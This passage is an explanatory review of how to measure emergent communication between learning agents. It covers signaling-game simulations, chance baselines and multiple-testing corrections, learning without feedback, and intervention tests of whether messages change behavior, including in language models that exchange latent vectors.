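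Barrett's learners sometimes got stuck in this code. In about 10% of runs with three states, their success rate was still near 2/3 after a million plays. In one such run, the receiver responded to the shared signal with B 62% of the time and C 38% of the time. Like the perfect codes, this one is a Nash equilibrium. The failure rate rose to 22% of runs with four states and 59% with eight.

If the agents had only two signals for the three states, they would have to use one signal for two of the states. A success rate of 2/3 would then be the highest possible and give a gain of 1. When Barrett simulated this game, every run approached that rate.

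Partial codes are harder to spot when some states occur more often than others. Barrett ran the three-state, three-signal game 100 times for each of several state distributions. The gains in the table are calculated from his results, with the success rate of a constant guess as the floor and 100% as the ceiling.

| State probabilities | Constant guess | Final success rate | Share of runs | Gain |
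|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33% | 100% | 92% | 1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33% | 67% | 8% | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 12% | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 8% | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 63% | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 37% | 0 |

A final success rate of 80% can come from a partial code or from no communication at all, depending on how common the states are. Barrett conjectured that these learners never settle below 50% if they have at least as many signals as states, and inferred that some more or less efficient language always evolves. The inference doesn't hold for skewed distributions. In 37 of the 100 runs where one state had a probability of 0.8, the agents did no better than a receiver that always gave the same response. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains why evolving populations can end up in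 a similar position. When one state is much more likely than the other, simply acting as if it holds succeeds so often that signaling may never get established.

A fixed cutoff for success is risky. A code that merges two of eight equally common states scores 87.5%, and would pass a cutoff of 80%. A breakdown by state would expose the problem, because success rates would be low for the merged states and near 100% for the others.

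Averages can also hide real codes. In one of Cochran and Barrett's human sessions, several senders consistently used the signals in opposite ways, and the success rate over 60 rounds was only 53%. Receivers didn't know which sender they were facing, so they couldn't adapt to each one. If half of the senders use "zo" for red and half use it for green, a receiver that can't tell them apart will succeed only half the time, even if every sender is consistent.

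Barrett suggests measuring the efficiency of a language by the Shannon information in its signals. The code that merges B and C carries 0.92 of a possible 1.58 bits about the state, or 58%, while its gain is 50%. The two measures can also give opposite results. When a red-green pair fails every time, its signals carry a full bit, the most possible, but its gain is −1. Gain is the better measure of whether the agents succeed, while information is better for detecting a consistent sender whose receiver has the code backwards.

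### Could it be luck?

Suppose a pair picks the target from four equally likely candidates in 35 of 100 exchanges. Guessing would succeed 25 times on average, but it would rarely succeed exactly 25 times. If the exchanges are independent, the number of lucky successes follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least 35 is:

P = Σ (100 choose k) · (1/4)^k · (3/4)^(100−k), summed from k = 35 to 100, ≈ 0.016

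A guessing pair would do this well about once in 61 tries, a probability of 0.016. That is good evidence against guessing, but 0.016 is not the probability that this pair is guessing, which also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the pair could communicate. The figure also doesn't measure how well they communicate. If the ceiling is 100%, the gain is only 0.13. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 26% to 45%, which corresponds to gains between 0.01 and 0.27.

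Smaller samples need higher scores to distinguish success from chance. Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces often face this problem because they have few trials per person. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites a demonstration that classifiers could reach 70% accuracy on a two-way choice in small data sets even when the labels were meaningless. With four options, *See, Hear, or Feel* counts 24 correct trials out of 72 (33%), or 8 out of 18 (44%), as significant at the 5% level.

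Both thresholds are slightly too lenient. A guesser gets 8 or more out of 18 right 5.7% of the time, so the threshold should be 9, and with 72 trials it should be 25. The likely cause is a standard software function that *From pronounced to imagined* describes. It returns the smallest score that a guesser stays at or below at least 95% of the time, so only higher scores are significant. The error is small with 72 trials but serious with very few. With six trials the function returns 3, and a guesser gets at least 3 right 17% of the time.

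The binomial test also assumes that exchanges are independent and equally likely to succeed. These assumptions fail when agents are still learning or when a listener eliminates past targets. One alternative is to shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis many times to see what scores arise by chance. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* does this for each participant, rerunning the whole classification procedure each time.

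An observer of two agents could shuffle the states in the log against the responses, which keeps the frequency of each state and response but breaks the link between them. The score on the shuffled log may be lower than that of the best constant guess. With state probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a receiver that gives the four responses in the same proportions will score about 52% on the shuffled log. If its real score is 60%, its responses depend on the state, yet it would do better by ignoring the signals and always choosing the common state. Shuffling would also destroy any pattern over time, so a receiver that ignored the signals and alternated in step with the light would look like a good communicator.

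### The best of many pairs

Suppose the pair with 35 successes was the best of 20 pairs. If all 20 were guessing, the chance that at least one would reach 35 is 1 − (1 − 0.016)^20, or about 28%, so the score is no longer strong evidence against guessing. The same applies if one pair trains 20 times from different starting points and the researcher reports the best run.

Researchers testing a language model often try many prompts, which are the instructions and examples given to the model, and report the one with the highest accuracy. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of *t* prompts should be compared with the best of *t* random guessers. For a two-way choice with 100 questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%, while the usual baseline is 50%. They tested six models on 16 tasks with up to 200 prompts each. The best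 prompt beat the usual baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it failed to beat the stronger one.

An observer can instead require a higher score from each pair. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. In *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, the correction for 14 tests raised the required score from 167 to 175 out of 300. For 20 pairs with 100 exchanges each and four candidates, it raises the requirement from 33 successes to 39, so the pair with 35 would no longer pass. If more data are available, the simplest remedy is to test the best pair again on new exchanges. The ordinary baseline then applies, because the observer chose the pair before seeing the new scores.

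Estimating how often a training method produces pairs that communicate perfectly requires testing many pairs, because even a million exchanges between one pair only show how well that pair communicates. Cochran and Barrett ran their two-state, two-signal game in eight sessions, and seven approached an optimal convention. The sample size for a claim about how reliably people develop such a convention is therefore eight, however many rounds each session lasted.

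### Measuring the floor with a control

For many tasks, there is no formula for the score expected by chance. Brandizzi distinguishes games that consist only of communication from games where it helps with something else, such as navigation, negotiation or finding a hidden traitor. Agents can often make progress in the second kind without communicating. A chance rate of 1/M means little when the task is to reach a destination without colliding.

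The observer can then train other agents on the same task with no communication channel. Suppose they reach the destination 40% of the time, and agents with a channel reach it 60% of the time. To estimate a ceiling, the observer can train a third group whose receivers see the sender's information directly. If that group succeeds 90% of the time, the channel provides (60 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.4, of the estimated maximum gain. All three rates are estimates, so each needs enough training runs, and the binomial test against a fixed baseline is no longer appropriate.

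Training agents without a channel is a different test from cutting the channel after training. Agents that have learned to rely on messages may fail badly without them because they never trained that way, even if other agents could do the task well without messages. Scrambling the messages of trained agents likewise tests whether those agents depend on the messages, not whether the task requires them.

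A control is reliable only to the extent that its agents find good silent strategies. If the trained listeners never learned to eliminate past targets, they would score 25% in a game where a better silent listener could score 52%, and the observer would set the floor too low. Calculating the floor is therefore preferable when the observer knows the frequencies, the context and the number of attempts. If the task is simple enough to use both methods, a control that scores above the calculated floor suggests that information is reaching the receiver by some other route.

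### What a report should include

Peters and colleagues name the comparison of results as one of the remaining problems in research on emergent language. A success rate is much easier to compare if the report also includes:

- what counted as a success, and whether the agents were still learning
- how many states there were, how common each was, and how many signals the agents could use
- what else the receiver had to go on, including candidates, shared context, past rounds and extra attempts
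- the floor and the ceiling, and whether they came from a calculation or a control
- the success rate for each state
- the number of exchanges, pairs and training runs, including any that the researchers left out

The main result for the pair with 35 successes could then fit in a few lines: "After training, the pair identified the target in 35 of 100 new exchanges. There were four equally likely candidates in random order, four signals, one attempt per exchange and no record of past targets. The floor was 25%, the ceiling was 100%, and the gain was 0.13 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.27). We had selected this pair as the best of 20 in an earlier test."

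## Agents that learn to communicate without being told whether they succeeded

If A and B stopped earning points, neither would get any feedback after a signal, but they could still learn from the situation in which it arrives. Blythe and Fisch give the example of two people who haven't eaten for hours and are probably both hungry. If one rubs her stomach, the other can connect the gesture with his own hunger, though neither confirms anything. After enough such occasions both may use the gesture for hunger, but only an observer who could see both of their states would know this.

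### Learning from repeated co-occurrence

The same method works when a signal could be about several things, if the situations vary. Suppose there are 100 things to talk about and a random five are present on each occasion. A learner who hears "zo" for the first time has five candidates for its meaning. The next time someone uses "zo" for the same thing, there is an 85% chance that none of the other four candidates is present, so two occasions are usually enough to identify the meaning if speakers use the word consistently. If the same five things were present every time, the learner could never narrow down the candidates this way.

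Vogt and Coumans (2003), in *Investigating social interaction strategies for bootstrapping lexicon development*, compared this kind of learning with two easier kinds. They had children in mind. According to research they cite, adults in some cultures don't speak directly to a child until it has used a few words, and such children learn their first words somewhat more slowly. In the simulations, a population of agents starts with no words, and a speaker invents a word for any meaning it can't yet name. The agents play one of three games:

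- In the observational game, the speaker shows the hearer the topic before naming it.
- In the guessing game, both agents see the same five meanings, the speaker names one, and the hearer picks one. Both then find out whether the pick was right.
- The selfish game is the guessing game without the last step. Vogt and Coumans chose the name because the agents behave as if they didn't care whether they mean the same thing.

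When an agent in the selfish game hears a word, it adds one to that word's count for each of the five meanings present. A meaning's score is its count divided by the word's total. If the agent has heard "zo" twice and only one meaning was present both times, that meaning scores 2/10 and the other eight score 1/10 each. The speaker adds one to its own count for the word and the topic whether or not the hearer understood, so the speaker's habits grow stronger through use alone.

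Vogt and Coumans repeated each simulation ten times, with 100 meanings and 50,000 games each time. They measured success over the last 2,500 games. They also measured coherence, the average rate at which agents would choose the same word for a meaning.

| Agents | Selfish: success | Selfish: coherence | Other two games: success | Other two games: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.5% | 0.83 | 100% | 1.00 |
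| 6 | at least 93.4% | 0.11 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10 | at least 93.4% | about 0.05 | 100% | about 1.00 |
| 20 | 62.7% | 0.02 | 100% | about 0.90 |

Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so even the 20 agents in the selfish game communicated well above chance, with a gain of 0.53. Coherence was low among ten agents, who almost never chose the same word for a meaning, yet they understood each other more than 90% of the time. They had learned to understand one another's words without adopting them, as two people can converse while each speaks their own language. Together they used about 350 words for the 100 meanings. An observer who compared only what the agents said would have concluded that they had almost no common language.

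Some of the drop in success with 20 agents may come from lack of practice. Every population played the same number of games, so each agent took part in 50,000 games in a population of two but only about 5,000 in a population of 20. Lack of practice can't explain the low coherence, which settled early.

Coherence and success improved in another set of simulations, which replaced the agents over time. Adults only spoke and learners only listened. After every 10,000 games, the learners became the adults and new learners arrived. By the tenth generation, the selfish game with a population of ten had reached a coherence of about 0.85 and a success rate near 100%. With a population of 20, success rose to 84.3%, and coherence was still increasing when the simulation ended.

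Forgetting may be the reason. Counts in the selfish game only grow, so an agent never drops a word it has learned, but a new generation loses every word that its members didn't pick up. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* compares several models and proposes three requirements for conventional signaling: a way to create and pass on information about what signals refer to, a bias against ambiguity, and some loss of information. The generational results fit this proposal, but Vogt and Coumans didn't test it directly by giving agents in a fixed population a way to forget.

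Variation between situations matters just as much. When Vogt earlier tried the selfish game on real robots, they did no better than chance. Their world contained only three or four objects, so most of a word's possible meanings were present every time the robots heard it.

### Agents with different concepts

Vogt and Coumans gave every agent the same 100 meanings, but they describe 2001 simulations by A. D. M. Smith in which two agents had to create their own. Each agent develops categories by trying to tell one object apart from the others in view. If it can't, it refines its categories, for example by splitting a range of sizes into large and small. Because the agents have different experiences, one may end up with fine distinctions of size and the other of brightness. They then learn words by counting how often words and meanings occur together, again without feedback. Vogt and Coumans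 consider their own coherence of 0.83 for two agents consistent with Smith's result. Because Smith used only two agents, his simulations couldn't show the collapse in coherence that Vogt and Coumans found in larger groups.

Smith (2003), in *Evolving Communication through the Inference of Meaning*, showed that such agents can communicate about objects using their own individual meanings. A speaker that thinks of a stone as the small one and a hearer that thinks of it as the dark one can still settle on the same stone. Success depended largely on how similar the agents' concepts were, and the concepts were more likely to become similar when the agents used the structure of their environment to form them. Similarity mattered less if the agents assumed mutual exclusivity, meaning that different words have different meanings. They could then communicate successfully even with very different concepts.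 An observer who scores only the choice of object will not detect that the agents' concepts differ.

### One exchange in the Blythe and Fisch model

Blythe and Fisch, whose paper appeared in *PLOS Complex Systems* in 2025, returned to fixed meanings and asked when agents without feedback can create a shared code in a large society. Their model has M meanings and S signals, and at the start every agent uses every signal equally often for every meaning. Each exchange between a sender and a receiver has five steps:

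1. The sender divides its attention among the meanings. The weights add up to 1, and each weight is the probability that the sender picks that meaning as the topic.
2. The sender recalls the signals that it has interpreted as that meaning when it was a receiver. It picks one in proportion to the strength of those memories.
3. The receiver combines its own attention with its own memories to interpret the signal.
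4. The receiver stores the signal under the meaning it has settled on, as a new memory of strength 1.
5. The receiver's older memories under that meaning shrink by a fraction λ, the forgetting rate.

The interpretation step uses Bayes' rule. If ρ(m) is the receiver's attention to meaning m, and φ(s|m) is how often it would use signal s for m, the probability that it interprets s as m is:

P(m|s) = φ(s|m)ρ(m) / Σ φ(s|μ)ρ(μ), summed over all meanings μ

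Here the receiver uses its own habits to estimate everyone else's. It also has a background memory of total strength α, divided equally among the signals. This memory never fades, so an agent that forgot everything else would go back to using all signals equally.

Suppose the only meanings are "hungry" and "tired", the only signals are "zo" and "ku", and α is 0.05. A receiver with no memories yet gives 60% of its attention to hunger and hears "zo". It has no reason to connect "zo" with either meaning, so it interprets the signal as "hungry" with a probability of 60%. If it does, it will then use "zo" for "hungry" about 98% of the time, because (1 + 0.025)/(1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.976.

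In the next exchange, the receiver gives only 40% of its attention to hunger. If it hears "zo" again, it still has a 57% chance of choosing "hungry". If it hears "ku", which it has never heard before, it has a 97% chance of choosing "tired". Interpreting "zo" once has changed how the receiver interprets both signals, which is much the same effect as Smith's assumption of mutual exclusivity has.

Even if the sender of that first "zo" was actually tired, the receiver would have stored the same memory at the same strength. It treats every interpretation as correct, so by its own record it has understood 100% of the signals it has received, even when the agents understand nothing. With 55 meanings and no variation in attention, about 18 of 1,000 interpretations would be right by luck, but the receiver would have recorded all 1,000 as correct. Its habits may also become very regular, which would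 make its interpretations more confident but no more accurate.

Blythe and Fisch use a blind test to find the true success rate. They pick two agents and a topic at random, then calculate how often the receiver would identify the topic from the signal alone. Neither agent could run this test, because it requires knowing the habits of both.

### When a shared code emerges

Whether communication emerges depends on forgetting and on three other quantities. The certainty C, the measure of how much an agent's attention shifts between exchanges, has this formula:

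C = Σ Var[ρ(m)] / (1 − Σ E[ρ(m)]²), summed over all meanings m

The numerator adds up the variances of the attention weights, and the denominator is the largest value that this sum could have.

The alignment A (not the agent A) measures how closely the sender's attention correlates with the receiver's. It can range from −1 to 1. In the simulations it is never negative, and the two agents have identical weights with probability A and independent weights otherwise.

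The variation V measures how differently the agents use signals for the same meaning. It uses the same formula as C, with signal frequencies in place of attention weights and agents in place of exchanges. If there are two agents, and one uses "zo" for "hungry" 66% of the time and the other 34% of the time, V is about 0.1.

Blythe and Fisch find that communication grows from nothing if:

λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V))

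The left side is the pull of forgetting, which returns agents to using all signals equally. The right side is the tendency of a signal with a small lead to extend it. With λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the left side is 0.0005. If C = 0.05, A = 1 and V = 0.1, the right side is:

0.05 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9/1.1) ≈ 0.0082

That is about 16 times the left side, so a shared code should emerge. With V = 0, the right side becomes 0.05 × 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the condition fails even though the agents' attention is perfectly aligned. If their attention were any less aligned, the right side would be negative.

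Very little variation is needed at these settings. V just above 0.005 is enough, which for two agents and two signals means that one agent uses "zo" for "hungry" about 54% of the time and the other about 46%. Lower alignment requires more variation. At V = 0.1, A has to exceed about 0.83, but at V = 0.3 it only has to exceed about 0.55. Too much variation is harmful, because the right side falls back to zero as V approaches 1. An experimenter can't set V directly, because the differences between agents arise from chance events in their exchanges. Blythe and Fisch estimate the size of these differences from the other parameters.

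The condition doesn't include the number of agents, signals or meanings. V depends slightly on the number of meanings, but the effect is negligible when there are many. Blythe and Fisch conclude that a code can emerge in a society of any size, as long as its members mix well enough that each meets a representative sample of the others.

Their simulations support the mathematics reasonably well. With 55 meanings and either 5 or 11 signals, the communicative gain was close to the predicted values. Communication also emerged in some cases where, according to the condition, it shouldn't have. Blythe and Fisch suspect that lucky fluctuations in small societies caused this, which could also explain why some earlier simulations worked only with a few agents. Confirming this would take simulations of much larger societies, which they found too slow to run. The claim about societies of any size therefore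 rests mainly on the equations, which assume many meanings and a small C.

### Why differences between agents help

Agents need to differ before they can agree, because the average of two different habits shifts as the agents interact. Suppose one agent uses "zo" for "hungry" 80% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. Each moves toward the other at a speed proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its own rate of using "zo". That gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first agent and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. The second, less settled agent moves up one and a half times as fast as the other moves down, so their average rises above 70%.

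Chance then creates a new gap between the agents, and closing it pushes the average up again. Forgetting keeps pulling the average back toward 50%, so it rises only if the gaps are large enough to outweigh forgetting. If the two agents are identical, there is no gap to close, and only forgetting moves the average. If the agents had started at 40% and 20%, the same process would have pushed "zo" down and "ku" up. The majority signal tends to gain, although no agent has information about which signal that is.

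This also explains why a larger society need not be a problem. Random events that affect the society's average tend to cancel out when there are many agents, but the differences between individual agents don't shrink as the society grows.

### Learning with feedback, or with nothing to guess

Blythe and Fisch also tried the model with feedback, so that receivers store a signal only if they interpreted it correctly. After a failure, their older memories still fade but nothing replaces them. When attention gives no clue to the topic (C = 0), communication starts from nothing only if M is below 1/(λα), which is 2,000 when λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05.

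With more meanings than that, early guesses succeed so rarely that failures erase any lead a signal gains. An existing code can survive beyond this limit. For 12 signals, the equations allow a stable code with up to about 6,500 meanings, but agents starting without a code would need a lot of luck to develop one that large. The simulations of this version used only 24 to 48 meanings and 20 or 40 agents.

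Feedback is not necessarily worse than no feedback. The limit comes from how this model treats failure, as Blythe and Fisch acknowledge. In Vogt and Coumans's guessing game, a hearer that picks the wrong meaning finds out the right one and can connect the word with it, so it learns from failures too. Blythe and Fisch claim only that feedback might get in the way while a communication system is first forming.

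At the other extreme, C and A both equal 1, and the receiver always knows the topic before the signal arrives, as when a clap of thunder gets everyone's attention. The receiver then interprets every signal correctly, so its perfect record is accurate in this case, but the resulting code is worse. Because the receiver doesn't need the signals, each meaning gets one by chance, and several meanings may share a signal while other signals go unused. If 14 meanings each get one of 12 signals at random, they use about 8.5 of the signals on average. In a blind test the agents would succeed about 60% of the time, compared with 86% for the best possible code. Simulations with five agents closely matched this random pattern.

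### How much does alignment give away?

A skeptic could say that by including aligned attention, the model assumes some of what it is meant to explain. If the receiver tends to be thinking of what the sender is thinking of, the agents partly understand each other before any signal is sent.

The head start can be small. With 55 meanings, C = 0.05 and A = 1, two agents that ignored signals would agree on the topic about 6.7% of the time, compared with 1.8% for random guessing. If V stays at 0.1 and there are 11 signals, the equations predict a blind success rate of nearly 20%, the maximum for that many signals. The agents share no context in the blind test, so this success has to come from the code, which alignment helped them build but which they can use without it.

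Blythe and Fisch reply that alignment doesn't depend on communication. Two people can be hungry at the same time because neither has eaten, or look at the same thing because it made a noise. They also cite brain-imaging studies suggesting that people's mental states can become correlated before either produces a signal. This answers the charge of circularity, which was also the problem with pointing in the signal redundancy paradox. But the example with V = 0.1 still needs an alignment above 0.83, which in the simulations means that sender and receiver have exactly the same attention weights in more than four out of five exchanges. Blythe and Fisch infer that species with a limited capacity for shared attention couldn't create a large learned communication system in this way.

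The alignment also has to be positive. If two agents eat in shifts, agent 1 is hungry whenever agent 2 is full, and vice versa. Agent 1 says "zo" when it is hungry. Agent 2 is full then, so it learns that "zo" means "full" and later says "zo" when it is full. Agent 1 is hungry again by then, which seems to confirm its own use of the word. The pair could continue forever with perfectly regular signals and opposite interpretations. Blythe and Fisch simulated only alignments between 0 and 1, which leaves out this case, where A is −1. The two agents could not discover the mistake from their own records, but an observer who knew when each had eaten would see it at once.

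The model also gives all agents the same meanings and signals from the beginning, which Blythe and Fisch call a major limitation. They suggest that transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, might overcome it. Transformers represent meanings as vectors and learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. A population of transformers, exposed to correlated views of the same world and trained to predict one another's output, might develop a common set of categories without any explicit reward. Blythe and Fisch propose this for future work and report no experiments with transformers.

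## Testing whether messages change behavior

An agent's messages can follow a pattern even if no other agent uses them. Suppose A has two switches of its own, and usually sends "zo" before pressing left and "ku" before pressing right. An observer with a log of A's messages and presses could soon predict the presses from the messages, but A could have produced the same log with the wire to B cut.

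*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behavior. A's log is evidence only of positive signaling. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures researchers were using and found that most detect signaling but not listening.

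### Mutual information

A common way to measure positive signaling is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a message m and an action a, the formula is:

I = Σ p(m, a) · ln[p(m, a) / (p(m) · p(a))], summed over all messages and actions

Here p(m, a) is how often the message and the action occur together, and p(m) · p(a) is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so I = 0.

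Suppose A sends each signal half the time and then presses the matching switch 90% of the time. "Zo" and left occur together in 45% of rounds, compared with 25% if they were unrelated, and the same goes for "ku" and right. The two mismatched combinations each occur in 5% of rounds. This gives:

I = 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.37

Lowe and colleagues call the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action "speaker consistency". Mutual information is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A signal can give at most one bit of information about which of two equally common presses occurs.

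### Orderly messages that never arrived

The experiment used matrix games, in which two agents each choose an action and each has a payoff table giving its reward for every combination of actions. Before they act, one agent sends a message and the other replies. Both agents see the messages and both payoff tables. The smallest games have two actions per agent and four possible messages.

When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. They each settled on one action or, if their interests were directly opposed, cycled between actions. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random payoffs for every round, which made partners harder to predict. With this change, the messages carried information about the sender's next action. Speaker consistency in the 2×2 games averaged 0.202, about as informative as a two-signal code that matches the sender's next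 action 81% of the time.

They also trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before delivery, so nothing an agent sent could affect its partner. Speaker consistency, calculated from the original messages, was still 0.198.

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
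| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents' rewards barely changed either. In the 2×2 games they averaged 1.43 with the real messages and 1.42 with the random ones.

The messages were orderly because of how the networks were built. Each agent had shared layers that processed the payoffs, followed by one output layer for the action and another for the message. For the agent to choose actions well, the shared layers had to produce different values when different actions were needed. The message layer received the same values, so the messages tended to vary with the action too, even if that layer's weights stayed random. Giving actions and messages separate networks reduced speaker consistency to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues write that it disappeared completely, which is too strong for the 4×4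 games, where it was still 0.124, compared with the 0.008 expected from purely random messages.

To find out why the agents didn't use this information, Lowe and colleagues trained other networks to predict an agent's action from what its partner could see. Leaving out the message hardly reduced the networks' accuracy, because the payoff tables already revealed most of what it contained.

### Changing only the message

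To detect listening, the observer has to interfere. Lowe and colleagues propose a measure called the causal influence of communication, which works as follows:

1. Choose a situation and hold fixed everything the receiver sees except the message.
2. Deliver each possible message in turn and record the receiver's probability of taking each action.
3. Weight each message by how likely the sender is to send it in that situation, and calculate the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action.
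4. Repeat this for many situations and average the results.

Suppose B presses left 90% of the time on "zo" and 10% of the time on "ku", and both signals are equally likely. The influence is 0.37 nats, the same as for A's log, but here it measures how much the message changes B's behavior. If B pressed left 60% of the time whichever signal it received, the influence would be 0.

This weighting can hide a message's effect on the receiver. In one of Lewis's perfect codes, the sender always sends "zo" when the light is red. With the light held fixed, only "zo" has any weight, so the measure gives 0 even though "ku" would have made the receiver press the other switch. Weighting the messages equally gives the same receiver 0.69. The problem was probably small in the 2×2 games, because the senders there still varied their messages a good deal within a situation.

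In 89.3% of those games, the message's influence was within 2% of the smallest value observed, so changing the message had almost no effect. The same was true of 97.9% of the 4×4 games and 99.9% of the 8×8 games.

### A minimum that wasn't zero

The smallest value was 1.386 in the 2×2 games, 1.792 in the 4×4 games and 2.303 in the 8×8 games. The 2×2 value can't be ordinary mutual information, which is 0 when a receiver ignores its messages and can't exceed 0.69 when there are only two actions. The three values are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of messages available in each size of game.

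Lowe and colleagues don't explain the minimum, and their algorithm as printed would give 0 for ignored messages. A small error in the calculation would account for the difference. The overall probability of an action, p(a), should be the sum of p(m, a) over all messages. If the program averaged these values instead, p(a) would be too small by a factor of M, the number of messages. Every logarithm in the formula, and therefore the final result, would then be too large by ln M. This explanation fits all three minimums, but it is an inference from the numbers.

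Subtracting the minimum from the 2×2 average of 1.408 leaves 0.022 nats of influence, about 3% of the most that two actions allow. Someone who assumed that no influence meant a score of 0 would have mistaken the 1.408 for very strong listening. Because the 2% cutoff also depends on the minimum, it allows 0.028 nats of influence in the 2×2 games but 0.046 in the 8×8 games. The percentages for different sizes are therefore not strictly comparable.

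Each measure needs its own null value, the score it gives when messages are random. For speaker consistency, this is 0.001 in the 2×2 games and 0.016 in the 8×8 games, above zero because some messages and actions coincide by chance in any finite sample. For context independence, which measures how closely each concept is tied to a single message, it is 0.137 in the 2×2 games and 0.021 in the 8×8 games. The null value for context independence therefore falls as the games get larger, while the one for speaker consistency rises.

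An observer can often directly measure the score to expect without communication. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapt measures of signaling and listening to language models. They test signaling against shuffled labels and listening against the differences between repeated, identical runs.

### Listening that an average can hide

An observer who can't alter messages might calculate the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action across a whole log. Lowe and colleagues show how this measure, called instantaneous coordination, can miss listening completely. Suppose A truthfully announces which switch it presses. B earns a point by pressing the same switch in half of the rounds and the opposite switch in the other half. B knows which kind of round it is and always responds correctly. Over the whole log, B presses left after half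 of the "zo" signals and right after the other half, so the mutual information is 0. But within each kind of round, the signal determines B's press.

Messages can also change how language models behave. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied four small models playing repeated two-player games. In one condition, each player sent a non-binding sentence before every move. Players changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time with messages and 63.8% without. To isolate the effect of the latest message, the researchers replayed recorded decisions, changing that message but keeping the history the same.

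In one test, the partner's message either appealed to mutual benefit or put the partner's own interests first. The choice of message changed the expected rate of switching for Google's Gemma 2 9B by 11.9 points when the partner had just made the cooperative move, and by 24.3 points in the opposite direction when the partner had just made the other move. Averaging the two gives a difference of only about 6 points, which greatly understates Gemma's response.

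The choice of control matters too. For another model, Falcon 3 7B, the partner's real messages reduced expected switching by 4.4 points compared with no message, but unrelated filler text reduced it by 4.8, so the reduction alone does not show that Falcon responded to what the messages said. The reduction vanished when Lorè and colleagues presented the filler as the partner's message. Falcon also had the largest interaction between message and history of the four models, so it can hardly have been ignoring the content.

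### What each intervention can get wrong

An observer with access to the agents can interfere in several ways, and each can mislead.

| Intervention | How it can overstate communication | How it can understate communication |
|---|---|---|
| Train agents with and without a channel | The channel adds computation or a random cue that both agents can use | Agents without a channel do as well by another strategy |
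| Silence the channel after training | The receiver fails because silence is unfamiliar | The message reaches the receiver by another route |
| Shuffle messages between trials | Wrong messages mislead, so the loss exceeds what the right ones add | Many messages suit more than one trial |
| Substitute a chosen message | The new message also differs in format, length or apparent author | The receiver treats these two messages alike but would respond to others |

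Lowe and colleagues point out that silencing trained agents can make them fail even if their usual messages contained nothing useful. The same objection applies to the paper's formal definition of positive listening, because it compares an agent's response to a message with its response to a string of zeros.

Shuffling avoids giving the receiver unfamiliar input, since the sender produced every message. But it can be a weak test if there are few distinct messages. If the only signals are a red light and a green light, a shuffled signal is the right one about half the time, so a perfect pair would still succeed in about 50% of rounds.

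### Language models that exchange vectors

These distinctions are now important for systems in which language models pass each other internal numbers instead of text. People can't read these messages, so intervention is one of the few ways to find out whether they have any effect. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a system that takes the vectors from the sending model's last layer, passes them through a small trained adapter, and inserts them into the receiving model's input where word vectors would normally go. LatentMAS instead passes on the sender's key-value cache, the stored result of its computation on everything it has processed so far.

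Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether LatentMAS and two similar systems, KVComm and C2C, transfer content. The sender saw four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word. The receiver, which was the language model Qwen3-8B in each system, saw only a question about which of the four names went with a given word. It answered 1,500 questions with each kind of message, and the table gives its accuracy.

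| System | Right message | Message about irrelevant facts | Message from another question | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 24% | 23% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 21% | 23% | 6% |

LatentMAS clearly transferred the facts, and KVComm transferred some of them. Silencing C2C cut accuracy from 23% to 6%, but a message from another question worked just as well as the right one, so the test found no sign that the receiver got the facts it needed. Cheng and colleagues tested C2C only in its released configuration, and don't claim that its gains on other tasks are false.

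The LatentMAS results also show that a wrong message can mislead the receiver, so it isn't a neutral baseline. With messages about irrelevant facts, the receiver was right 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four names. It did much worse with messages from other questions because it relied on them. About 64% of its answers matched the correct answer to the question the message came from. The right message therefore raised accuracy by about 76 points compared with irrelevant facts, but by 89 points compared with misleading messages.

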